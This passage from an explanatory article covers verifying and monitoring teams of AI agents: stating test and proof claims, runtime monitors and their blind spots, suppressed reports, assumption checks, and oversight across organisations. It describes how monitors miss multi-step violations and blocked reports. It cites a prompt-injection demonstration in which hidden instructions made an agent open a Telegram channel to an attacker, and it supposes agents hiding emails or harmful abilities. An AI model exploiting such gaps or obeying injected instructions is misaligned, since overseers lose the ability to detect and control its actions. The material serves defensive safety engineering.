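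Tools for such tests are appearing. Paliskara and colleagues released three of their environments as a benchmark called MAMUBench, and Jones released magelab, a program for running experiments with teams of language models. The published experiments are still small compared with some of the teams developers now run. The largest groups in Anthropic's game-building experiment had 80 agents. Three months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem under several layers of safety controls.

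## Stating the result and checking its assumptions in use

A usable claim includes the property, the agents and their versions, the number of agents, the assumptions about partners and the environment, the method, and the degree of confidence. Without these details, someone who reads that "the platoon is safe" or "the team passed its tests" cannot tell whether the result still applies with ten more agents, a newer model or an unfamiliar partner. The table gives these details for the safe-gap rule for cars and for Anthropic's experiment in which agents had to pool facts to choose the better of two options.

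| | Proof: safe gap | Test: pooling facts |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No car runs into the car ahead of it | The group chooses the better option |
| Agents | Cars with any software that keep the required gap (28.3 m at 20 m/s), react within 1 second without accelerating, and then brake at 6 to 8 m/s² | Copies of Mythos 5, with the prompts used in the experiment |
| Number | Any | Four |
| Assumptions | The first car never slows faster than 8 m/s², nothing cuts in, and sensors measure gaps and speeds correctly | New tasks resemble the tested ones, and no outside agents take part |
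| Method | Proof for two cars, extended down the line | 400 episodes |
| Confidence | Certain, as far as real cars match the model | Success rate of about 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 81 to 88 |

"Cars that follow this rule cannot crash" would overstate the proof. It omits the limit on the lead car's braking, and a car that follows at 28.3 m and brakes at only 6 m/s² will hit a lead car that brakes at 10 m/s². It also covers all crashes, including those that a car causes by cutting in, while the proof covers only rear-end collisions. "Mythos 5 agents pool their information reliably" would overstate the test result. It omits the failure rate of about 15 per cent, and a reader might apply it to a group of 40.

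The two confidence entries are not comparable. The proof has no error rate, so any doubt about it concerns its assumptions, such as whether the brakes perform as specified. The range for the test covers only chance variation between episodes like the ones Anthropic ran.

### What one run can show

Assumptions that held when checked can fail later, so the system needs monitoring while in use. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor compares what it observes with a formal property. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives monitors three possible verdicts: true, false, and "?" for undecided. No later event can change a correct verdict of true or false.

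For the two robots that share a doorway, the verdict on "the robots are never in the doorway together" stays at "?" unless a violation turns it to false. It never becomes true, however long the robots comply. The verdict on "robot 1 eventually gets through" becomes true when the robot does so, but it can never become false. The verdict on "robot 1 keeps getting through again and again, forever" stays at "?" for as long as the monitor runs.

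These limits apply when the monitor must allow for any future behaviour. Bollig shows that a model of the system can let the monitor reach verdicts it otherwise could not. If robots in the model never move again after shutting down, the monitor can declare the doorway permanently safe as soon as one robot has shut down outside it. It can also infer a fault that it cannot see if the fault always leads to a visible sign that never appears otherwise. These verdicts may be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

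Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) that standard monitors cannot detect an information leak, because it shows only when several runs are compared. Suppose the public output of a group of agents must depend only on public inputs. A monitor can compare two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets. If the public outputs differ, the group has violated the requirement, but if they match, another pair of secrets might still produce a difference.

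Checking a limit on a rate, such as "the second agent wrongly approves at most 1 per cent of refunds", also takes many cases, since no single approval breaks it. The monitor has to count, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that ordinary temporal logic has no arithmetic, so limits on rates call for a richer specification language. The measured rate also comes from a sample, so it has the same margin of error as a test of that size.

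### Monitors that each see one agent

Monitoring each agent separately is easier than collecting all the agents' actions in one place, but it misses violations made up of several steps that are each permitted. For example, one agent may be allowed to read customer records and another to send email outside the company. If the first passes a record to the second, and the second emails it out, neither agent's monitor detects a forbidden action. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) likewise points out that checks on single events miss attacks that consist of a chain of tool calls.

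Separate monitors can also miss something that their combined observations would reveal. In a warehouse version of an abstract example from Bollig, a robot either leaves through exit 1, leaves through exit 2, or breaks down inside. Each exit has a monitor that observes only that exit. If the robot breaks down, neither monitor detects anything, and neither can rule out that the robot used the other exit. Together, their observations would immediately show that it is stuck. To address this, *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014) describes a scheme in which each monitor keeps a list of the situations that its own observations allow, and removes some when it receives information from the others.

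Combining reports from different agents works only if the reports arrive. Suppose a central monitor has a report that agent 1 read a customer record, and no report from agent 2. Either agent 2 did nothing, or it emailed the record and someone blocked its report. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so answering "violation" would be wrong if agent 2 did nothing, and answering "no violation" would be wrong if it emailed the record.

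Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, turned this argument into a theorem. It covers violations that can be proved from a finite set of events contributed by at least two agents. If an adversary can suppress reports, any monitor that always answers by a deadline and is never wrong must sometimes answer "unknown".

To keep such answers rare, the monitor must check whether its evidence is complete. In the system that Kekatos and colleagues built, each agent numbers its events. If event 7 arrives without event 6, the monitor can infer that event 6 happened and that its report is missing. Losing the report of the latest event leaves no such gap, so each agent also regularly sends the highest number it has used. If this message fails to arrive in time, the monitor treats the agent as silent and stops giving the all-clear. This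 adds one message per agent per period, however many events there are.

Kekatos and colleagues tried this on a robot swarm whose plans came from a language model. When they introduced faults, their monitor never gave a false all-clear, while a simpler monitor that used whatever reports arrived gave three. That difference is small, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proof, which assumes that agents report their own actions truthfully. Detecting an agent that hides its emails requires an independent record, such as the mail server's log.

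### Turning an assumption into a check

If a proof shows that an agent keeps its guarantee *G* whenever the assumption *A* holds, a monitor for *A* extends the result to

(*A* ⇒ *G*) ∧ (not *A* ⇒ alarm)

where ⇒ means "implies". For the safe gap, *A* is that the car ahead never slows faster than 8 m/s², so the follower measures how fast it slows and raises an alarm above that limit.

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² from 20 m/s, the follower can still stop in time if the alarm makes it brake at about 7.1 m/s² or harder after its 1-second reaction time. If its brakes cannot do that, the follower has to act before the alarm, for example by keeping a longer gap behind any car whose braking limit is unknown.

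Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, show how much can depend on where the monitor sits. Their example is a program that calculates the length of a journey from a list of points. Each point is on its own line and consists of a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor sees only the numbers that the program has read, and checks that they are in range and that the times never go backwards. Two versions of the program react differently when the format changes:

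| Change in the input | Version that reads number by number | Version that reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds altitude | Mistakes altitudes for times, and probably sets off repeated alarms | Ignores the altitude and works correctly |
| The line breaks disappear | Works correctly | Reads only the first point and gives a wrong distance, with no alarm |

In the last case, the one point that the monitor receives is valid. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest ending the list with the number of points, so that the monitor can detect whether any are missing. Before release, developers can also compare the inputs that the assumption allows with those that the monitor accepts. The monitor will miss a violation if it accepts an input that the assumption doesn't allow.

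Some assumptions, such as whether a road is dry, can only be estimated. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) uses monitors that each output a confidence that an assumption holds, and combines these confidences. If a proof needs two assumptions and each has a 95 per cent probability of holding, the probability that both hold is at least 90 per cent, even if they tend to fail at different times.

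### Changes that void a result

Some changes affect the claim so directly that developers should repeat the check before relying on it again.

| Change | Results that lapse | Results that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests, measured responses, and proofs about the old network | Proofs about the surrounding software that let the model produce any text |
| More agents | Tests of smaller groups | Proofs for any number of agents, or for all numbers above a threshold |
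| New tool | Any list of what the agents can achieve together | Limits that the software enforces on every tool |
| New channel | Proofs that certain agents cannot exchange information | Proofs that already assume agents share everything |
| Unknown partner | Tests with known partners | Guarantees for a class of partners, if the new one belongs to it |

Developers don't always make these changes themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, warns that an agent can acquire new channels while it is running. It cites a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions made an agent set up a Telegram connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. Customers can also change the system. If a customer sends an AI agent to talk to a company's support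 chatbot, a system that was tested with humans now contains an agent that the company doesn't control.

The software around the agents can catch many of these changes by comparing the current model version, number of agents, tools, channels and partners with those in the claim. It can then block anything new until someone has repeated the check. A monitor also needs the list of agents, because it can't detect when an agent it has no record of has gone silent.

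Gradual changes are harder to catch this way. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens compete for the same places and have adapted their strategies. The agent itself may not have changed, so its developers have to update the test environment as well as watch for changes in the agent.

### When the agents belong to different organisations

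The checks described so far depend on someone being able to see the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can read every log, test the agents together and shut any of them down. If several organisations operate under shared rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do, each can inspect and stop only its own agents, while the marketplace can monitor interactions between agents and suspend participants. On the open internet, there may be no shared rules or operator, and a company may not know whether it is dealing with an agent.

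Under shared rules, no participant can test the assembled system alone, because it cannot run the others' agents in its own test environment. It can simulate them, for instance with copies of its own agent, but the result depends on how well it guesses what the others have built. A better test requires a shared environment where every participant runs its real agents.

A single participant also cannot reconstruct an incident that crosses the boundary, because each has only its own logs. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities for agents and records that each participant signs. A signature shows that a participant vouches for its record, but not that the record is true. Detecting price collusion likewise requires data on many sellers at once, which the marketplace can collect more easily than any seller can.

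Acting in time is also harder across a boundary. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this. Once the deal is made, the buyer cannot cancel it alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

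On the open internet, even the number of independent partners can be unknown. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners. A hundred good reviews of a partner may therefore all come from one person. A single test can show that a partner is able to do something harmful, but no number of tests can show that it lacks the ability if it has a reason to hide it.

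The framework of Reid and colleagues is better evidence of who could carry out a check than of how often failures occur. They consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents to one another, and they describe some of the failures on the open internet as theoretical. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of their report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), goes too far when it states that nobody can identify multi-agent failures by examining individual agents. That claim, like a similar one by Spera, holds only for agents examined in isolation. A company can check its own agent against a contract without seeing inside its partner's agent, and then monitor whether the partner agent's visible behaviour meets the contract's assumption.

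The safest assumption about unknown partners is that they may do anything. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown partner as a possible adversary and restricting what one's own agent can do. A company can still prove a claim such as "no partner can make our agent pay more than $100 without a person's approval", provided every payment goes through software that the company controls. It cannot prove this way that its agent will get a fair price.
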